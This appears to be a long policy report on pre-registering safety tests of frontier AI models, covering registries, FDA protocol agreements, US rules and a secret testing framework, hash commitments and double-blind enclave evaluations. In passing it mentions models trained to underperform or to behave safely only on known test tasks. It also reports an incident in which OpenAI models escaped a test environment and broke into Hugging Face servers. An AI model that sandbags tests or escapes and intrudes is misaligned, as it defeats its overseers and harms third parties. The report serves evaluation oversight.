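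A government institute can read material that a public registry could not publish, and its experts can object to a weak plan. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has agreements to evaluate models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that these covered Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. A developer already giving CAISI a model could send its own protocol with it.

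The institute would need enough staff to read the protocol. The Brennan Center, a legal policy organization, notes that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies in charge of a new classified testing process. Government testers can also be swayed by results they have already seen, so an institute should file the plans for its own tests with someone else, such as a partner institute abroad.

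A private auditor can often start sooner than a government body, but the developer usually pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year if this one objects too often. For human uplift trials, an ethics committee may already hold a dated protocol, because universities and hospitals normally submit studies with volunteers for ethics review before recruitment. The committee's job is to protect the volunteers, so it may not ask what result would show that the model is dangerous.

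An evaluator can also split the protocol between two places. For the 100-question test, the developer could put the purpose, the 50% cut-off and the promised safeguards on OSF, and send the questions, prompts and marking guide to a government institute. Outsiders could then check the decision against the public part, while the institute checked how the test was run.

### What a dedicated registry would need

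A registry built for AI evaluations is still mostly an idea. PREP-Eval calls only for a time-stamped repository, and the p-hacking study used AsPredicted. A dedicated registry could do more than either, but only if its rules close the gaps in general registries.

The registry would need an identifier for every test and every model. The developer would print the test's identifier in its model report so readers could find the plan behind each score. Readers could use the model's identifier to list every registered test of that model and see which ones had no results. A product name is not enough, because some checkpoints never get one. The registry could issue a neutral code for each unreleased checkpoint and link it to the product name on release.

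The form would also need to require the details that evaluators most like to leave open, such as elicitation effort, the treatment of missing answers and the decision rule. ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers hold back the full statistical plan until they submit results, a weakness that an AI registry could avoid by asking for the whole protocol at the start and sealing the dangerous parts. The public entry might show the developer, the model's identifying code, the general type of danger, the cut-off and the date when results are due.

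Whoever registers an evaluation should also have to post the results or explain why they are missing. The deadline should be no later than the model's release, with a separate limit for models that are never released, because otherwise a company could bury a bad result by abandoning the model. Some explanations would be valid, such as an outside tester losing access halfway through or a result being too dangerous to publish. In the second case, the registry could mark the entry "completed, results held by the UK institute".

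The registry would also need a penalty for breaking the rules. A non-profit could do little more than publicly mark an entry as overdue. A government could fine the developer, although the FDA's record with drug trials suggests that fining powers achieve little if the regulator rarely uses them. Institutes, auditors and large customers could apply pressure without a new law by refusing to rely on any safety result without a registry number.

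The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes something similar for research. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance to a registry, ideally one linked to a journal that promised to publish the results whatever they were. Others could then avoid repeating failed ideas. The post also suggests that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results that no person would have time for, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

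Its author then argued against the idea. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed experiment if they don't trust the people who ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, and the people best qualified to review might have better uses for their time. Writing up negative results also takes effort that researchers may prefer to put into other work. The registry would not cover private work, and it would need support from much of the field. The author concluded that the full version did not seem "a very good idea" and preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

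Several of these burdens are lighter for safety tests of frontier models. Only a handful of companies build such models, and they already write reports on their tests, so a registry would need fewer participants and less extra writing. The protocols would still need review, because a registry full of vague ones would let developers look respectable with little effort.

The post's point about leaks applies with more force to frontier testing. Listing dangerous research in a registry draws attention to it, and omitting it may leave a gap that a novice could notice and fill in, though the author suspects this argument is too broad because it would count against any clear map of the field. A more practical worry is that a researcher who registers an experiment and then publishes nothing may reveal that the result was alarming. For a frontier developer, an overdue entry on biological weapons would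 attract journalists and competitors within days. Standard explanations for unpublished results would help, provided developers used them for harmless results as well as alarming ones.

*AI Model Registries* proposes a much stronger institution, a compulsory national database that would list models instead of tests. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security standards, and the methods and results of any evaluations. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The paper compares this database with existing US registries of medical devices, nuclear material and dangerous biological agents, which regulators use to track who is handling a hazardous product and how.

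This would not be pre-registration, because the developer could submit the method and the result together at any time before deployment. The proposal also lets developers keep information up to date for only the most capable models in each family. That reduces paperwork but could leave out the weaker checkpoints that an evaluation registry would need to track.

The two kinds of registry could still share a list of model identifiers, and the model registry has the better plan for enforcement. Governments would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for breaking the rules, and businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so developers who didn't register would risk losing sales. An evaluation registry could copy the rule for businesses by requiring each model's entry to link to a protocol dated before the tests.

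### A precedent in drug regulation

The closest precedent for filing a test plan with a government is the FDA's special protocol assessment. A drug company sends the FDA the protocol of a planned trial, usually a large late-stage trial meant to support the drug's approval, with specific questions about the design. The FDA recommends doing this at least 90 days before the trial starts and aims to reply within 45 days. If the two sides agree on matters such as the trial's size, main outcome and analysis, they record the agreement in writing.

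The agreement binds both the company and the FDA. Once the trial has begun, they can change it only by another written agreement, or if the FDA identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. This gives the company some protection against the FDA objecting to the method because it dislikes the result. In return, the company loses the freedom to pick a new main outcome after seeing the data. Approval still depends on what the trial finds.

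The FDA used the exception for new science in October 2013, when it withdrew its agreement to the design of a trial of Vascepa, a heart drug derived from fish oil and made by Amarin. Amarin had followed the agreed plan, and the trial had met its goal of lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA withdrew its agreement because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in patients already taking statins would prevent heart attacks. A larger trial that counted heart attacks and other cardiovascular events later succeeded, and the FDA broadened the drug's approval in 2019.

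An AI institute could offer a similar agreement. Before the 100-question test, it might confirm that the questions are hard enough, that five days of prompt tuning is a fair effort, and that a score below 50% would support a release without the extra safeguards. It could reopen the agreement if someone found a much better way of drawing out the model's knowledge. The institute would have to review the protocol while the developer is still training the model, because a 45-day review would be too slow if it started only when the model was finished.

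Developers would have less reason to take part than drug companies do, because neither CAISI nor the UK institute approves AI models for sale. Drug trials of this kind also usually have to appear in the public registry, in addition to the confidential filing with the FDA, so outsiders know a trial exists even if they can't read the correspondence about its design.

### What current rules require developers to file

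The main rules for frontier developers mostly require a general safety policy in advance and an account of the tests later. None requires developers to file a test protocol before testing.

| Rule | What the developer provides | When | Test protocol filed before testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and model report, both to the EU's AI Office | Framework within five business days of its confirmation; report by release, with a short extension in some cases | No |
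| California's SB 53 | Public safety framework and report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Report by deployment; summaries normally every three months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public safety framework; incident reports | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | From 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Outside auditor and internal safety team | By 31 December 2026 | No |

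The EU Code comes closest to pre-registration. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define risk tiers in a framework, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and給 the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office therefore has a dated version of the thresholds to compare with the later model report. It doesn't receive the prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring rules until the developer reports the results.

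California's law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to describe in a framework how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which gives the public a dated record of changes like those Anthropic made to its threshold for biological weapons. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company could therefore make registration enforceable by promising in its framework to lodge every protocol with an outside body before testing.

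*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, reports that New York has opened a register of large developers ahead of its law taking effect, but the register does not list their tests. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who arrives months after a release can look for a dated plan in the company's files but cannot create one afterward. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. Unless Congress added a duty to file test plans, the federal law would have the same gap.

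In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

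These auditors could become a practical place to lodge protocols. They will be under contract to the companies that run the tests, and the minimum standards are not due until January. A standard requiring auditors to receive each protocol before the first run would add little work. Without that requirement, an auditor may see only the finished results.

### The unpublished US testing framework

The US government has built its own confidential system for reviewing frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

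The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing AI models.

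Under this arrangement, the government chooses the cut-off, so a company can't move it after seeing its score, as it could in its own tests. But outsiders can't tell whether the NSA set the cut-off before or after seeing a particular model's results, and the order doesn't require the agency to lodge the benchmark with anyone else.

On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete. Many observers expected to read the framework because the order had not classified it, although the test threshold was classified. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that companies outside the process could not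 see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

People briefed on the framework described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release. That would reduce the risk of testing the wrong checkpoint, but the reported details don't cover how the government will score or interpret a test.

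On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The non-profit argued that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that independent evaluators cannot tell whether their work duplicates or conflicts with the government's. It contrasted the unpublished framework with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on that incident about six weeks later.

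The complaint also disputes how voluntary the system is. In June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide with ninety minutes' notice, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. This might make a company hesitate to refuse a voluntary review, though the complaint doesn't show that any company joined for that reason.

In September the government released the first documents, totaling 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out and could learn little more than that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides also reached an agreement on the request in September, but the government later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information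 on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's refusal letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. An accompanying index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. In another 28 records, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early. The first of these dates from 25 June, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

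The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless the government has since classified the document. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The test itself would stay secret even if Protect Democracy won completely, because the group isn't suing for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

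### What a confidential filing can show the public

The government's index gives the secret framework's title, date and length without revealing its contents. A public registry would print these details, among others. Protect Democracy needed 84 days and a lawsuit to get them. An institute that held AI test protocols could publish the same details about each protocol on the day it arrived.

Freedom of information requests are a poor substitute. Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute) reports that a simple request to the US Department of Education took an average of 171 days. Other agencies may be faster, but a reply after 171 days would come long after a 30-day review had ended and the model had gone on sale. The government also withheld the records about trusted partners partly as confidential commercial information. A developer could often make a good case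 for withholding its test protocol on the same grounds, since the protocol might reveal an unreleased product.

After testing, the institute could also compare the sealed protocol with the results and publish a short statement of whether the developer followed the plan, how many times it departed from it and whether the model reached the cut-off. This would answer the main question about a release without revealing any test items. It would also give the developer a reason to file a protocol it could follow.

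Readers would still depend on the institute's competence and honesty. An institute under political pressure might overlook a deviation by a favoured company, and nobody outside could check. A second holder, such as an auditor or a foreign institute, would make such a lapse harder to hide. The developer could also publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the sealed protocol, so that the institute could not quietly accept a different version later.

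## Proving the date while keeping the test secret

Publishing the full protocol of a safety test can spoil the test, but keeping it secret stops outsiders from checking whether the testers followed it. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), kept details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". AISI also says in its research agenda that the work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods.

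A leak can give dangerous details to people who might misuse them, and it can also push the score in either direction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. An accidental leak is more likely to raise the score. If the questions end up in the training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers, and a test of dangerous knowledge will make it look more capable than it is. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a 2024 study that they say found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

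Evaluators can sometimes avoid the conflict by publishing the plan and withholding only the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary testing programme that starts with image analysis. The evaluation plan is online, but the models run on test data that NIST keeps sealed off. But in a test of weapons knowledge, the prompts and marking guide may be as sensitive as the questions, so the evaluator needs a way to prove the date of a document that nobody else can read.

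### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

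The evaluator in the 100-question example could use it as follows:

1. Finish the protocol, including the questions, prompts, marking guide and 50% cut-off, and save it as one file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the file.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that gives it an independent date, and keep the file private.
5. Run the test.
6. Release the file, including the random string, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

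If the two hashes match, the file existed in exactly that form when the evaluator published the first one.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose the evaluator publishes the hash of only the secret cut-off, a whole number from 1 to 100. An outsider can hash all 100 numbers and find the match in a tiny fraction of a second. Hashing a longer document doesn't help much if it follows a public template, because the outsider can fill in everything except the number. But if the evaluator adds a random string of 128 bits (32 hexadecimal characters) before hashing, the outsider has to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for each possible cut-off, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second.

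The evaluator has to keep the hashed file unchanged. Opening it in a word processor and saving it again can change hidden data, and then the hashes won't match even though the text is the same. An evaluator who loses the random string can't prove the date either. Readers can't tell whether these failures are accidental or deliberate, so they should treat any of them as a failed check.

A single hash also forces the evaluator to reveal everything or nothing. The evaluator can avoid this by computing a separate hash for each part of the protocol, each with its own random string. After the release, it could publish the prompts and marking guide but show the questions only to a government institute, which would compute their hash and announce whether it matched. Outsiders would have to trust the institute's announcement, but they wouldn't need to see the questions about weapons.

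Publishing a hash does not oblige anyone to disclose the file behind it, so a developer that dislikes its result could keep the file secret and hope everyone forgets about it. The public entry should therefore state when the developer will disclose the file and to whom, and readers should treat a missed date as a broken promise.

### Who vouches for the date

A hash does not contain a date, so somebody has to record when the evaluator published it. The main options differ in how easily the evaluator or a friend could backdate the record.

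| Where the hash goes | What supports the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, such as OSF | The registry's own records | Readers have to trust the registry's staff and security |
| Trusted timestamp service | The service's digital signature on the hash and the time | The service, or a thief with its signing key, could backdate an entry, and the evaluator can hide unwanted receipts |
| Public append-only log | Copies of the log held by many people | The date may be accurate only to within a few hours |
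| Version-control tag | The evaluator's own repository | The owner can alter it |

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change old ones without being noticed. Each new entry includes a hash computed from earlier entries, so altering an old entry would change the hashes in all later ones, and anyone with an older copy could spot the difference. Bitcoin's transaction record works this way, and some timestamp services store hashes in it.

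Version-control software such as Git keeps successive versions of a set of files, and a tag is a label that the owner attaches to one version. The owner can later move the tag to another version or rewrite the project's history. The dates come from the clock on the owner's computer, which the owner can set to any time. A tag is therefore weak evidence for a suspicious outsider unless somebody independent copied the repository on the claimed date.

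*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* combines a tag with a SHA-256 hash. The study examined whether models could work out the laws of three unfamiliar worlds from plain descriptions of events. In one, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration. For each world, the researcher kept the locked prompts, criteria and judging scripts in one file, wrote the hash of the file's content into its header and tagged that version. Whenever somebody tried to save a change to the repository, an automated check recomputed the hash and rejected the change if it didn't match the one in the header.

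The judging rules had to be fixed in advance because much of the marking was open to interpretation. Two AI models judged each answer, and a person reviewed their disagreements if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a round, a threshold the researcher had also registered. In the world where a push sets speed, GPT-5.5 passed every content test in all five trials, but its rules were too repetitive or disorganised in three of them, so it scored two out of five. Claude Opus 4.7 scored three. If the researcher had dropped the requirement for well-organised rules after seeing these results, GPT-5.5 would have finished first with five out of five.

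The study's lock is better at catching careless edits than dishonest ones, though the study describes it as making such changes impossible. Whoever controls the repository could change the criteria, put a new hash in the header so that the automated check passes, and then rewrite the history to hide the change. Recording the original hash with an outside registry or log would have taken a few minutes and made the change detectable.

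### What a timestamp cannot show

No timestamp can rule out an earlier, secret run. A developer could run the 100-question test on Monday, get a score of 47, and register a cut-off of 50 on Tuesday. If the model had scored 53, the developer could have registered 55. Either plan would be correctly dated before the official test on Wednesday.

Access logs can expose some of these secret runs. When an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model through the developer's servers, the developer can record when the evaluator first connected. If that was after registration, the evaluator probably hadn't tried the test on that model before registering. The log should contain times and account names but not prompts, because evaluators often ask developers not to keep copies of their questions. Logs are weaker evidence when a developer tests its own model, since the developer controls them. The developer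 could give an auditor direct access to the logs, or deposit a hash of each day's log so that it couldn't later delete entries undetected.

A more reliable safeguard is for someone else to hold the questions until the developer has registered its plan. The developer then can't have run the test beforehand, though it may have learned a lot from similar tests.

Outside feedback before testing makes a secret run less useful to the developer. Suppose the developer that scored 47 on Monday sends its plan to a government institute, which asks for harder questions and a cut-off of 40. The developer no longer knows which verdict the plan will produce. This works only if the reviewers can insist on changes, because otherwise the developer can reject any that threaten its preferred result.

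Hashes also make it easier for a developer to register several plans and reveal only the one that suits its results. It could publish 100 hashes, one for each cut-off from 1 to 100, and nobody else could tell that the plans were almost identical, because each file would contain a different random string. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-identical entries, but that check needs the plans' text, so it would not work on hashes.

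A registry could number the plans for each model and publish the total, so that readers who saw "entry 3 of 7" in a model report would ask about the other six. Readers should ignore any hash from outside the registry, because a developer could collect any number of private receipts from a timestamp service.

### Registering before the model exists

The most direct way to rule out a secret run is to register a test for a model that nobody has built or released yet, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah did in the p-hacking study. They recommend testing the first eligible model to come out, and defining eligibility precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a new model qualifies. Their rule covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and special-purpose versions.

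The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before powerful chatbots were available to the public, so the researchers took the correct share of AI reviews to be 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

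Thomas and colleagues then acted as a researcher who wants a false result. They tried 11 configurations, varying the prompt, the model's settings, and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches of ten. One prompt described polished wording as possible evidence of AI writing. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation, or "hack", if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. For each hack, they checked whether it also worked on the next model released.

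| Test | Hacks found | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The first two rows mostly cover models that were already available. Grok 4.20, the model used in the registered test, came out six days after the researchers filed their plan. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that failed is roughly 49% to 97%.

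GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. Including it made the result look less favorable. The last model on the list, GPT-5.3 Chat, had five hacks, and all five failed on Grok.

The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day at least 53 times in 100 on about 31% of its attempts. About 69% of its "hacks" would therefore fail at the next attempt by chance, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, their threshold for statistical significance. In this task, the method may mostly have filtered out lucky scores, which is still useful because a dishonest researcher can exploit luck as easily as a leading prompt.

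The peer-review task gives better evidence that real manipulations can fail to carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the human reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches, while the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled none as AI-written. Even in this task, 14 of the 23 hacks depended on only three or four reviews.

Thomas and colleagues also looked at more cunning strategies, in which a researcher registers whichever configuration had produced the most extreme result or had worked most often. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they considered one company's models at a time, at least half failed, though some of these groups were very small. The method did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers altered the food-diary data to contain a true difference, a new model detected it about as often as a second run of the old one. The median wait for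 a new model was about ten days.

Waiting for a newer model would not give the same protection, because a researcher who hasn't committed to a configuration can search again when the model arrives. Four of the six models released after the registration were vulnerable to at least one hack.

### Why safety tests fit this method only partly

A researcher studying peer reviews can use whichever suitable model comes out next, but a developer deciding whether to release Model M needs a result for M itself. The developer has probably been running versions of M for weeks before it is ready for testing. Successive checkpoints of one model are also likely to be more alike than models from different companies, so a trick that worked on an earlier checkpoint may well work on the final one.

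The developer could still use part of the idea by registering the test before it starts training Model M. At that point it can't have tested any checkpoint of M, and it knows the results only for older models. An outside evaluator could register before the developer grants it access.

Some of the rules would have to change for a safety test. Thomas and colleagues fix the exact prompt in advance, but a prompt designed for an older model may not reveal everything a newer one can do. The 100-question protocol avoids this by fixing only how the testers search for a prompt. Thomas and colleagues also replace a model with the next one if more than half of its answers are invalid. A safety evaluator can't skip a model that is about to be released just because it refused most of the questions.

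### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test a private model on private questions without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Developers rarely give outsiders a copy of a model's weights. Outside evaluators have usually had to send their questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to an exam in which a student has seen the questions beforehand.

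The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

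Both evaluations took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave issues a signed hash of the software it is running, which lets each side check that nobody has substituted a different program. Google then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its prompts. The enclave runs their code only after both sides have approved it, and releases the output to the recipients they agreed on.

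OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the software, had tried a similar system with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, but used only public material, namely the 2019 model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. Access in AVERI's evaluation was as follows:

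| Material | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's responses | No | Yes | No |
| AVERI's findings | Yes, in a confidential report | Yes | No |

MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses, and that nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The public therefore learned that the method worked, but not how Gemini performed.

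The secrecy also depends on Google more than the design intended. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the model used some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and an evaluator that suspected Google of cheating would want someone else to sign and verify it.

The name "double-blind" can mislead readers who know it from medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who received the drug, so their hopes can't influence the results. In the pilot, neither side could see the other's secrets, but AVERI's graders knew they were marking a Google model. "Mutually confidential" would be more accurate. Google and its partners also call the model "frontier-class", which is generous for a model that Google had introduced a year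 earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

The pilot did not fix the analysis in advance. Trask and colleagues describe no step in which AVERI filed a cut-off, a decision rule or a plan for interpreting the results. MLCommons' working groups had already written criteria for what counted as a harmful response, which somewhat limited AVERI's freedom in judging responses. But AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them outside the enclave, so the signed hash, which covered the software inside it, did not cover their judgements.

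An evaluator could add registration to this system fairly easily. It would register a hash of its full plan before either side approved the code, and put as much of the grading as possible inside the enclave, where neither side could change it after seeing the responses. The enclave could also compute a hash of the model's weights, which would later help show whether the developer had released the same checkpoint. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices that could also prove a developer had run particular automated tests at regular intervals during training, which would make it harder to leave a checkpoint with unfavorable results out of the record.

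Trask and colleagues reported that the enclave added less than 5% in computing overhead. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, so an evaluator would have plenty of time to file a plan before the first prompt reached the model.

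## Changing the plan and checking the final report

Even a careful protocol can stop fitting the test once testing begins. The developer may replace the checkpoint, a tool may crash, or an engineer may find a much better prompt on the last day. Evaluators can change the plan in response to any of these, but how far readers should trust the result depends on what the evaluators knew when they made the change.

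### Three kinds of change

Willroth and Atherton's (2024) guide for psychologists lists five points at which researchers might depart from a plan, from before data collection to after they know the results of the planned analyses. Three categories are usually enough for AI evaluators.

| When and why the plan changes | Example from the 100-question test | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any results | During setup, the engineers find that the 8,000-token limit cuts off long answers, so they raise it | File a new dated version with the reason, keep the old one, and state what anyone has already run |
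| After some results, but without regard to them | The provider withdraws the grading model when it has marked 60 answers | Log the date, the cause and who had seen the scores, then regrade all the answers and report both sets of marks |
| Because of the results | The model scores 52, and the developer decides that the grader was too generous | Report the registered result first, with the new one beside it, labelled exploratory |

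Sometimes keeping a plan is worse than changing it. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe repairs to three of their own registered studies, in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. One study budgeted 50 units to pay 20 simulated workers. When a trial run produced no acceptable payment scheme, the researchers found that the study's other rules required at least 3 units per worker, or 60 in total. With 50 units, any proposal would have failed, and they might have concluded that language models can't design such schemes. They raised the budget to 100 before collecting data and recorded why, though they admit that choosing 100 was their own judgement.

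Chen and colleagues excluded the trial run from their data. An evaluator testing Model M should be more careful, because even a few trial answers can indicate the likely final score, so an amendment should list what anyone has already run.

Changes made after some results are in, supposedly without regard to them, are the hardest to judge because readers have to take the researchers' word about their motive. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in another of their studies, which crashed on its 38th pair of test cases. The plan required the program to redraw unworkable cases in both halves of each pair, but it did so only in the training half. They fixed the program, checked that the 37 pairs already saved contained no unworkable cases, and published the check so that readers could rerun it. Because all three repairs come from one research group, they show that the method is practical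 but not that it would expose a dishonest repair.

Willroth and Atherton advise against updating the registration once the results are known. They recommend that researchers instead include a table in the report that gives the original wording of each changed item, what was done instead, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on a reader's conclusions. A separate part of the table covers decisions that the plan left open.

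A change made because of the results is not always bad. According to *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), a deviation can raise or lower a test's severity (roughly, its chance of exposing a false claim), and can make the conclusion more valid. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, argues that registration doesn't help readers judge severity if researchers are allowed to deviate. His objection is weaker when the report gives both the planned and the changed analysis, because readers can see whether the verdict depends on the change, and stronger when nobody can run the planned analysis any more.

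Evaluators may worry that admitting they changed their plan will discredit them. Willroth and Atherton asked editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors disclosed the deviation and 1.3 if reviewers discovered it. The survey was small, and only 34 of the 170 editors contacted answered, so those who did may care about disclosure more than most.

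### Common problems during a test

If a new checkpoint arrives, the evaluator should never combine its answers with those of the earlier checkpoint into one score. The 100-question protocol already requires a separate test of whichever checkpoint the developer releases. If the developer could have recorded the questions during the first test, the evaluator needs a sealed reserve set of questions for the second.

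If the evaluation software breaks and has to be repaired, the evaluator must decide whether results from before and after the repair can be analyzed together. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four registered studies of a language model, sets a rule for this in its third study. If a repair changes what the software sends to the model, how it reads or scores the answers, or the order of the calls, the researchers must store the new results separately. They never had to use the rule. When one of their datasets fell 23 items short of the registered minimum, they kept the minimum and ran that dataset as exploratory.

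If someone finds a better prompt partway through a test, the team should finish the test with the registered prompt, then try the new one and label that result exploratory. If the new prompt gives a higher score on dangerous knowledge, the developer should take it seriously, because an attacker might find the same prompt. A lower score doesn't cancel the registered result.

**Access can be short.** The EU Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't adapt their tests or rerun failed ones. The plan should therefore rank the tests by importance, so that the evaluator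 doesn't choose which to drop after seeing early scores. The report should identify any unfinished tests, since readers may otherwise assume that the model passed them.

Charnock and colleagues warn that longer access carries a risk, because a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluator tests a version too different from the one released.

### Three faulty questions

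Suppose the developer in the 100-question example had registered the strictest of the three rules, which clears the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 50%. The model scores 41 out of 100. Its interval runs up to 50.6%, so it needs the extra safeguards.

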